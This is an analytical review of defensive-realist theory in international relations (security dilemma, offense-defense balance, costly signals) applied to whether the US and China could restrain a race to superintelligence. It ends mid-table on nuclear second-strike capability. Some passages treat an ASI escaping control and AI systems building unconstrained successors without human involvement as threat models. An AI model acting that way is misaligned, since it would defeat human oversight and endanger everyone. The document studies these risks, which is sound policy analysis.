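# Defensive realism and US–China strategic stability over AI

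## What defensive realism says about when rival states can be secure

Defensive realism is the theory in international relations that two rival states can often both be safe even if they cannot trust each other. Its proponents think that states mainly want security, and that whether they can have it without dominating their rivals depends largely on how easy it is to attack and whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense. American political scientists developed the theory between the late 1970s and the 1990s, mostly with armies and nuclear missiles in mind. Some writers now apply it to AI because the United States and China are both building a technology that could make attack easier or harder, and neither government can easily tell what the other means to do with it.

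All realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz used this condition to explain how states behave as a group. States must look after themselves, and they put survival first because a state that doesn't survive can't pursue any other goal. As Charles Glaser points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Waltz assumed only that states want at least security and allowed that they may want other things too. When a state grows too strong, it alarms other states, which arm or ally against it, a response Waltz called balancing. If balancing works, expansion tends to defeat itself, so a prudent state tries to keep its position rather than gain more power.

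Offensive realists also start from anarchy but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the standard statement of this view, John Mearsheimer argues that no government can be certain what another will want in twenty years, so the safest course is to get as much power as possible. Glaser (2003) compared the two schools' policies toward China in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*. Offensive realists wanted to slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority, while defensive realists wanted more cautious policies, including restraint in deploying national missile defenses.

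### Why states that want only safety still fight

Glaser said in GW Research (2011) that the United States and China could "potentially" end up in armed conflict even if both want only to keep what they have. Analysts disagree about whether China's aims are that limited.

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but Britain before the First World War had no equally harmless defence. It needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. British ministers saw clearly that the new German fleet threatened them, but they were much slower to see that their own fleet already put German colonies and commerce at risk.

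Leaders who miss this point make things worse, because they take the other side's alarm as evidence of aggressive intent. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation that claimed the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

Jervis analyzed the choice with two games in which each state either cooperates (holds back its arms) or defects (builds them). In the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, a state's first preference is mutual restraint, followed by arming alone, a mutual race, and finally being the only one to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is the same except that arming alone comes first, so in a single round a state does better by arming whatever the other does. Repeated play weakens the case for arming, because a state can then make its restraint depend on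 the other's.

What a state should do in the stag hunt turns on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Write CC for the value of mutual restraint, DC for arming alone, CD for holding back alone and DD for a race, and let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is the better bet when

p × CC + (1 − p) × CD > p × DC + (1 − p) × DD.

Jervis gave only rankings, but made-up numbers show how the payoffs interact. If CC is 4, DC is 3, DD is 2 and CD is 0, a state needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If CD rises to 1, so that being cheated hurts less, it only needs to be more than half sure. The state can hold back with less trust in its rival because a mistake would do it less harm.

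Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. A state with such a margin can wait to see what its rival does, which makes the rival less afraid. Inspection helps for the same reason, and so does dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm.

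Making a breakdown more harmful to both sides also encourages cooperation, but only up to a point. If a mutual race or war becomes worse for both than being exploited, the game turns into Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not back down, so a shared fear of disaster can lead to blackmail as easily as to restraint.

### Four worlds

Payoffs vary from case to case. To say something more general, Jervis picked out two variables that decide how badly the dilemma bites.

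One factor is the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given technology and geography. Jervis split it into two questions. The first, which governs arms races, is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attacking force. If defense is cheaper, each side can answer the other's buildup with a smaller one, and the race slows. The second, which governs crises, is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. Oceans, mountains, buffer zones, trenches and fortifications favor the defender. Weapons that are vulnerable on the ground but deadly once launched favor whoever strikes first.

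The other variable is distinguishability, whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, states content with what they have can recognize one another, others get warning when an aggressor buys offensive weapons, and governments can negotiate a ban on those weapons alone. Many diplomats thought the distinction was hopeless. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks between the world wars, said a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that there were clear cases on either side even if the line between them was not sharp. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy another country, while heavy tanks and mobile siege artillery are most useful to a state that plans to break through enemy defenses. Weapons in between are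 harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

States can sometimes create a distinction between offensive and defensive forces by agreement. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's navy was then too small to win far from home, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases on the way.

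Put together, the two variables give four worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell offense from defense | **Doubly dangerous.** Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. Expected policy: arm early, and strike first once war looks likely. | **A dilemma, but a manageable one.** Example: forts backed by mobile armies, as in most of history. Expected policy: keep moderate forces and react slowly to a rival's increases. |
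| Others can tell offense from defense | **No dilemma, but aggression is possible.** Example: both sides rely on missile submarines, and both can hunt submarines well. Expected policy: buy defensive forces and watch closely for offensive ones. | **Doubly stable.** Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that neither can find. Expected policy: buy only defensive forces; a state that buys others gives itself away. |

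Jervis argued that Europe's leaders before the First World War behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world. He thought that if they had understood what machine guns and trenches would do, they would have been in the doubly stable one, where even Germany, with enemies on both sides, could have been safe behind strong defenses. This is in some tension with another passage in the same article, where he wrote that for most of the period from 1871 to 1914 nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe. His larger claim, that leaders' beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology itself, still holds.

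### Nuclear retaliation and strategic stability

Jervis argued that nuclear rivals can be secure if each has second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. No defense can reliably stop a nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense if the victim can still destroy the attacker afterwards. For his purposes, that works as well as an advantage for the defense, so he did not place nuclear rivals in the top left corner of the table. Second-strike capability is also cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Both sides can have the capability at once, and neither then gains by firing first in a crisis. Each side can also keep it through large changes in the rival's arsenal, since protecting some missiles costs much less than acquiring the means to destroy all of them.

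The usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive" then reverse. Defenses that protect a state's cities become offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can threaten others freely. Very accurate warheads and the ability to find submarines also become offensive. In 1978, submarine-launched missiles came closest to being a purely defensive weapon, because they were too inaccurate to hit most military targets and useless for hunting other submarines.

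All this holds only as long as the ability to retaliate stays secure and leaders think it is enough. Jervis knew that many did not. Some American strategists believed that a bigger arsenal signaled resolve, or that a state could fight a nuclear war in small, controlled steps. Either belief would make the number of weapons matter again. Jervis argued that Washington could weaken such beliefs by repeatedly calling them nonsense, which is a lot to expect from declarations.

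Arms negotiators seek strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build arms. The governments of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev gave the term an official meaning in a joint statement of June 1990, in which they promised to seek agreements that would make nuclear forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike, and settle an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses. That definition suited two arsenals of roughly equal size. China has long had a much smaller arsenal, and its strategists speak instead of asymmetric stability, in which unequal forces can coexist safely as long as the stronger side cannot count on destroying all of the weaker side's weapons.

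Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the whole framework has become "more of a hindrance than a help" because its users treat arms control as mostly a technical matter of force structures and weapon counts. This criticism applies to parts of Jervis's article, but less to his discussion of payoffs, which includes fear, trust and domestic politics.

### Cooperation as self-help

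In "Realists as Optimists" (1994–95), Glaser argued that self-help can lead states to cooperate as well as compete. Many readers of Waltz had taken self-help to mean competition, since a state that can rely on nobody had better arm. But self-help means only that a state chooses for itself, which leaves open what a sensible state would choose. Racing is risky because a state may lose, and even if it wins, it may face a rival that is more frightened and therefore more dangerous. An entirely selfish state should want mutual limits if they would leave it better able to defend itself than a race would. In a 2003 essay, Glaser extended this reasoning to international institutions. A rational state will help build an inspection agency if the agency provides information the state could not get as well by other means. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had come close to this position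 around 1960; a later essay by Jervis lists among their postulates that arms control and security policy are not opposed.

Glaser accepts in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming is sometimes the right policy because a state's circumstances require it, so these arguments are not a general case for disarming.

How can a state show that it means no harm? Talk is cheap, so Glaser looked for actions that a security seeker would take more readily than a greedy state. By "greedy" he meant a state that would expand even if it were already safe. He preferred the word to "aggressive" because frightened states also attack, and because a state can be greedy and frightened at once. He found three such actions:

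- Arms control. A treaty that limits offensive weapons deprives a greedy state of the tools it wants, and costs a security seeker much less.
- Unilateral defense. A state can buy defensive forces even where offensive ones would give it more for the money. The larger the sacrifice, the more convincing the signal, but it works only if the rival can tell the two kinds of force apart.
- Unilateral restraint. A state can cut its forces below the level it believes it needs. A greedy state would be reluctant to run that risk. So, for good reason, would most others.

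*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use arms-control talks to pursue competitive aims in the name of peace, so a rival's willingness to negotiate is weak evidence that its intentions are peaceful. A rival's acceptance of limits that hurt its offensive plans is better evidence.

### When leaders imagine that conquest is easy

Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) starts from similar premises and asks why so many states have ignored the advice. His main answer is that conquest is easy, or that leaders believe it is. When they believe this, greedy states see opportunities, frightened ones seize buffer territory, and striking first looks more valuable. A state with a temporary lead thinks it must act before its rival catches up. Governments also hide their plans, spend less time bargaining, and present each other with faits accomplis.

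Van Evera concluded that great powers in modern times have seldom been able to conquer each other easily. But they have often believed they could, and that belief alone is enough to cause the effects described in the previous paragraph. The classic case is again 1914. Jervis traces the error to Bismarck's short, decisive victories a generation earlier, which led general staffs to expect that the next war would also be quick and easy, and that whoever mobilized first would win.

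According to the notes of *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that the frequency of war across broad historical periods contradicts what offense-defense theorists would predict.

### Objections

Mearsheimer (2011) made the broadest attack in *Realists as Idealists*, which criticized Glaser's 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*. In Glaser's theory, as GW Magazine summarized it, a state chooses its strategy by weighing its own motives, its material situation and what it knows about its rival. Mearsheimer objected that this is a theory of what states should do. Great powers have often acted differently, and defensive realists themselves call much of that behavior reckless. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that destroyed them. Mearsheimer wrote that the advice will interest only academics unless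 it includes an account of how governments would come to think differently.

Glaser had already answered part of this in 2003. A theory of rational choice identifies what a state should do in its situation, and a second theory, of misperception or bad domestic politics, explains why the state did something else. Jack Snyder and Van Evera both combined the two, but doing so makes the doctrine less distinctive. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1998) charged that realists were protecting their theory from contrary evidence by borrowing ideas they had once defined themselves against.

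Mearsheimer's other point is harder to answer. Even a government persuaded by Glaser lives among states that may be reckless, and reckless states are difficult to deter because they start wars that a careful state would avoid. Its allies may arrive late or not at all. It therefore has good reason to seek preponderance and may even have to consider preventive war, though Mearsheimer admits that this could make the reckless states more frightened and more aggressive. Jervis offers defensive realists their best reply, which is that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to guess right about its rivals, and can hold back first and respond later. This reply is strong when weapons allow secure retaliation, but weak if a single surprise could be fatal.

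Critics also say that nobody can measure the offense-defense balance, and Mearsheimer does not find the concept useful. History gives some support to this criticism. The general staffs of 1914 got the balance badly wrong, and Jervis, writing five years after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, could not say whether new anti-tank missiles had restored the defense's advantage. Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied in 1998 by defining the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on forces to hold it. They argued that anyone who can estimate how a campaign would go, as military planners already do, can estimate this ratio. *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998) followed with a set of letters in which three critics debated the theory's usefulness with Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition gives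 analysts something they can try to calculate, but it helps most with familiar weapons, because campaign analysis requires some idea of how the fighting would go.

Glaser, writing in 1997, took most seriously the objection that greedy states cause most conflict. Randall Schweller had argued in 1996 that where a greedy state exists there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its potential victims. Defensive realists cannot dismiss this objection, because their advice can fail badly when they misjudge a rival. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 1914, assumed Hitler's grievances were limited, and Jervis says this policy helped destroy Europe.

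Glaser's defense is that motives are usually mixed and that the right policy depends on the mixture. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) gives the standard prescription for a greedy state, which is to deter it by strengthening military advantages and making resolve clear. The same measures may increase the fear that drives an insecure state's behavior. If a state is both greedy and insecure, restraint can still help if it reduces fear more than it creates opportunity, as Glaser argued in a footnote to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. The only case in which he called one-sided concessions always a mistake was that of a greedy state that already feels safe. In the same notes, he conceded to Schweller that a security seeker facing a greedy rival starts to see expansion as useful for its own protection, which shifts its preferences from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma. Much therefore depends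 on judging the rival's motives correctly, which anarchy makes difficult.

Two states might keep competing even if each read the other's motives correctly. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms also give them leverage in other disputes, so they compete over more than territory. They can agree to limit their forces, but only so far, because neither can let itself become too tempting a target. The wasteful arming comes from a feedback loop. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gets less out of peace, which makes war relatively more attractive to it, so its rival must arm more to deter it. Uncertainty about whether the other side is greedy, which is central to the arguments of Jervis and Glaser, does not drive this loop.

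## Theoretical arguments that the United States and China could agree to restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) applied defensive realism to the race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They were responding to calls from people in Washington and the AI industry for an American crash program. A month earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, had recommended something like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Katzke and Futerman argued that the usual reasons for racing, if true, are reasons not to race.

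Their argument needs two premises. The first is that ASI would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat any rival, including by disabling its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This would require a sudden jump in capabilities, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The second is that states act rationally, understand what ASI could do, and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either premise, but take both from advocates of racing to show what follows from them. A reader who doubts that ASI could overturn nuclear deterrence need not accept the conclusion, but that doubt also removes the main reason to race.

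War is the most immediate of the three dangers in this argument. If an American project would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China has to treat it as a threat to its survival, and might judge a limited attack on the unfinished project less risky than waiting. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what ASI meant, but then the two countries wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide its progress, but the project would probably be too big. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would imply a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety. Tight security would stop China from stealing the results and narrowing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

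The second danger is losing control of the ASI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that it would be worse and more likely if the first premise is true. A system able to defeat every army would do more harm out of control than a weaker one, and a leap fast enough to leave all other states behind would allow less time to work out how to control the system.

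The third is concentrated power. Whoever ran the project, whether a company, an agency or one official, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman argue that a fast, secret and successful project could end the liberal democracy that Americans who want to race say they are defending. This argument is weaker support for a bargain with Beijing than the other two, because it gives Americans a reason to hold back, but China's leaders may not mind concentrated power as long as they hold it.

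If these dangers are large enough, each state prefers mutual restraint even to winning alone, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

### How much trust restraint would take

Katzke and Futerman give each side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With p as the probability that the rival complies, Jervis's inequality becomes

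10p + 0 × (1 − p) ≥ 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 1/9. A state should hold back even if it thinks there is only an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. On these numbers, Katzke and Futerman are right that verification could be far from perfect.

The argument does not determine the payoffs, though, and the 0 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which ranks being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. The table below varies them. Only the first row comes from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

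| Payoffs | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival complies is at least |
|---|---|
| As published | 1/9, or 11% |
| Restraint against a racer falls from 0 to −50 | 51/59, or 86% |
| The same, and mutual racing falls from 1 to −40 | 10/18, or 56% |
| As published, but racing against a restrained rival rises from 2 to 12 | No chance is high enough, because the game is now a prisoner's dilemma |

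The second row is a serious problem for the paper's optimism about verification, since few governments are 86 percent sure of anything their main rival does in secret. The third row shows the best reply. If a race would probably end in war or loss of control, it should score far less than 1, and a state gives up less by staying out. The argument depends on how much worse it is to stay out while a rival races than to race as well. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. A state that agreed with him would hold back whatever its rival did, but Katzke and Futerman don't ask states to be that selfless.

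They also give an example that points towards racing. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. To change its mind, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint, far above 11 percent. But the example leaves out war. If building also carried a separate 15 percent chance of provoking a ruinous attack, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be less risky.

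Trust also depends on whether outsiders can recognize a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman draw on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated throughout the economy. AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would pass, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product. Vaynman and Volpe sound less hopeful in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control and suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable. The companies closest to ASI also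 sell commercial products, so the distinction Katzke and Futerman rely on is hard to draw.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

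The strongest case for racing is roughly that if defeat would be permanent, a state needs near-certainty that its rival is complying with an agreement, and no inspection system is likely to provide it. Supporters add that the United States is ahead, and that a leader with a comfortable margin can stop for safety work when it has to, while two evenly matched states cannot. They also argue that if anyone is going to have such power, it should be a coalition of democracies. Someone who accepts all this can still regret the race and think a reliable treaty would be better.

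Katzke and Futerman's best answer is that a lead long enough to allow a pause also gives China the most reason to attack, so the United States probably cannot have both a safety buffer and a calm rival. An advocate of racing can reply that American nuclear forces would deter an attack while the project was unfinished. That is plausible, but it depends on China fearing retaliation more than permanent subjection, and the first premise makes subjection look very bad. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their critique applies to a dash for ASI and not to the more common American view that the country should keep a general lead in technology.

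Sarah Kreps argues for speed on different grounds in the RAND collection. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but states competing for military dominance have good reason to keep their progress secret.

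Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has moved some way between these camps. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, said that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. But *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China.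 A state in a trust dilemma would take much the same position.

Domestic pacing can gain only as much time as the American lead over China allows. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than that lead, so any solution must include China. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. This is Glaser's unilateral restraint with an option to reverse it, which makes it less risky to try but also less convincing as a signal.

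### Using AI to make defense dominant

Three other proposals try to change the payoffs. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wants to make it safer to hold back. His *Coercive Cooperation* argues that advanced AI could design defensive weapons and help to deploy them in huge numbers. The weapons would have built-in limits on their use, and inspection systems would reveal those limits without exposing other secrets. Using Jervis's four worlds, Drexler describes this as moving the great powers from the doubly dangerous world to the doubly stable one.

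Drexler assigns each side a payoff of 95 for mutual security. A state that achieves domination gets 100, its victim gets −100, and if both pursue domination, either outcome is possible. Taken literally, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since dominating a restrained rival beats mutual security by five points. But Drexler argues that nobody can count on winning. Suppose a state that races against a restrained rival wins with probability s and otherwise becomes the victim. Its expected payoff is 200s − 100, which is better than 95 only if s exceeds 97.5 percent. Because domination adds so little, even a small doubt about winning makes security the better choice. Drexler admits that the five points count only material welfare and leave out the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred soil. The dispute over Taiwan makes this a serious omission.

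Drexler thinks governments haven't already chosen this option because they don't know it is feasible, their armed forces are organized around winning, and each fears the other would exploit a move toward cooperation. A state that sees the opportunity should therefore press its rival to take it, mostly by warning of the dangers of an arms race that neither side can control. If the rival understands that mutual security is possible and still refuses, its refusal is some evidence of hostile intent.

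Drexler's argument about payoffs is easier to accept than his argument about technology. He offers little support for the claim that defense would win beyond the general principle that well-positioned AI can thwart any attack. An attacker would have AI too, and "well-positioned" assumes that the defender's AI was in place first. The transition could also be more dangerous than the situation before or after it, because a state halfway through building the defenses Drexler proposes would look to its rivals much like a state preparing to escape deterrence, as with Jervis's city defenses.

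### Reassurance from the leader

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if the United States seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage, it could remove other states' reason to attack first by convincing them that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that this would serve US interests, because the country would suffer severe harm even in a war it won.

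Patell and Guest's model suggests that the kind of costly signal Glaser recommended mostly stops working when one side could gain total dominance. In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If it doesn't, the leader gets a decisive advantage, which an aggressive leader can exploit to gain V.

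Suppose the leader signals restraint by making an immediate sacrifice that doesn't depend on what it does later. A restrained leader would give up as much as c to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as c + V because it also wants the chance to dominate. It can therefore copy any signal a restrained leader would be willing to send, so the rival learns nothing. A penalty only for breaking its word works better in principle, but it deters an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as V. A state that breaks a promise usually loses its reputation and some trade, which may matter little if it no longer needs anyone else. Even if the present government is sincere, the next one may feel differently once it actually holds the power.

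Patell and Guest still find measures that might help if the United States combined several of them:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- Congress could demand a say before any first strike.
- More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them if it broke its promise.
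- Engineers might build weapons that can fire only after an attack, an idea they trace to Drexler.

Proponents of restraint acknowledge several difficulties. Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse particular requests. Rivals would have trouble confirming that no secret system existed, and a system that obeyed its limits might help build a successor without those limits. Weapons that fire only in response would have to make up most of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to resist deception by both sides. Some gestures could backfire, since new rules for secret weapons programs might suggest that new weapons were on the way.

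Patell and Guest think reassurance may fail if a rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. For example, if a rival saw even odds that such an advantage is possible, even odds that the United States would then get it, and even odds that it would then abuse it, the rival would see only a one-in-eight chance of disaster. Modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from war. But the first two doubts would fade as an American project neared success, so avoiding war would depend more on reassurance just when the rival was most frightened.

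### Mutual threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because its own survival would be at stake whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. If every state expects sabotage, none should make such a bid. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In the terms used above, the threat makes racing alone less rewarding, and it makes restraint less dangerous because the restrained state could still stop a racer.

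Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the sharpest criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*: a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If so, it may as well continue its program. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a determined racer, who would have to spend heavily on protection and would face growing pressure. They also doubted that any state would persist in the face of sabotage. The first part of their answer is reasonable, but it describes how the threat would delay a determined racer, not how it would deter one.

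Critics also doubt that either country would know when to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither could carry out the threat on the necessary scale without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He fears a hair-trigger balance in which each side is nearly paranoid about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines, as when American generals leave open which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis objected that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react; Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. AI already helps build its successors,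 so a foreign intelligence service might struggle to tell when the research had become fully autonomous.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on secure retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by preemption and say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. But a system that depends on each side's readiness to strike first, even with limited means, fits badly with the 1990 definition of strategic stability and carries a heavier burden of proof.

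Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that the race itself creates the temptation to sabotage. If so, governments will face it whether or not anyone recommends MAIM, and agreed warnings, talks and verification would be safer than improvised attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage as a possible default, but describes its stability as uncertain, since each side would need to be able to see and stop the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

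This leads to a disagreement over protection. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways rivals would see as drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect its AI systems, make society more resilient, keep pace with China in AI, and exchange pledges with China not to attack each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) makes a similar case for resilience. This approach is closer than Hendrycks and Khoja's to Jervis's advice about surviving a rival's cheating. If resilience raised the payoff for restraint against a racing rival from −50 to −10 in the earlier example, the required trust would fall from 86 to 58 percent. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, which would give resilience time to work. A sudden leap of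 the kind Katzke and Futerman assume would give it much less time.

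## Technical evidence on whether AI favors offense or defense

Jervis's advice works best where defense has the advantage and outsiders can recognize preparations for attack. Whether AI puts the United States and China in that situation depends on the technology they would fight with. The arguments are fairly strong for nuclear weapons, mixed for computer networks, and weakest for superintelligence, where the case for or against racing depends on them most.

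### Computer networks

AI will probably affect cyber conflict early, because attack and defense are both done with software, and useful training data is easy to generate. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how better AI would change each one. An attacker needs only one success and chooses when to strike, while a defender designs the network, can monitor it, and can recover from damage. Lohn also reviewed 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis had compiled with two colleagues.

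Like Jervis, Lohn starts from how the offense-defense balance affects each side's reasons to attack, but writers on cyber conflict also measure the balance by what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how much leverage they give, and how much effort people must make to stay safe. These measures can conflict. For example, a small country that can threaten a rich one's many digital targets gains influence even if it attacks less often. Spending is also hard to use as a measure, because estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million. Lohn concludes that there is no single balance for AI to shift. AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and the result also depends on how capable the AI is and who has access to it. The review identifies 44 expected effects of AI, but nobody knows how to weigh them against one another.

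By late 2026 some of these effects were visible. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) described companies and institutions rushing to patch AI-discovered flaws before hackers could exploit them. It followed a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. The Trump administration said it had no indication that criminals had caused the outages or that they were linked, so they are poor evidence that attackers are winning. The article also noted that hurried patches can cause glitches of their own, which is a handicap for defenders.

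Attackers and defenders can use the same search to find software flaws. A flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has patched it, so easy, widespread searching may eventually favor defense. Until then, the advantage goes to whoever searches first and keeps the results secret. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a government was looking for flaws to patch or to exploit. One of the 48 propositions is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning roughly that an intruder who can steal files can usually also do damage.

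### Conventional forces

James Fearon expects AI to help defenders on land. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he reasons that better surveillance and targeting hurt an army taking territory because it has to cross open ground. He calls this a guess, and Taiwan may be an exception. At the start of an attack, China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to its missiles. The United States could disperse and hide them, but that would take time.

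Fearon also thinks that if both sides could hack each other's military networks, each would be less sure that a complicated operation would work, which he calls "a mild force for peace." That would change if one side could clean its own networks and blind the other's.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, expect AI to make conventional weapons harder to recognize. Crew quarters help identify a warship, but an autonomous warship doesn't need them, and a navy could fit missile launchers to a self-steering cargo ship.

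### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon's main argument is that a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense to escape nuclear retaliation. AI could bring a state closer to both capabilities without fully providing either.

| Use of AI | What would remove second-strike capability | What would only strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Locating and destroying practically all of them at once | Finding some of them, or tracking them some of the time |
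| Missile defense | Stopping practically every warhead, however it travels | Stopping more missiles than today |
| Attacking command systems | Silencing them until a second attack destroys the weapons | Disrupting them for a while |

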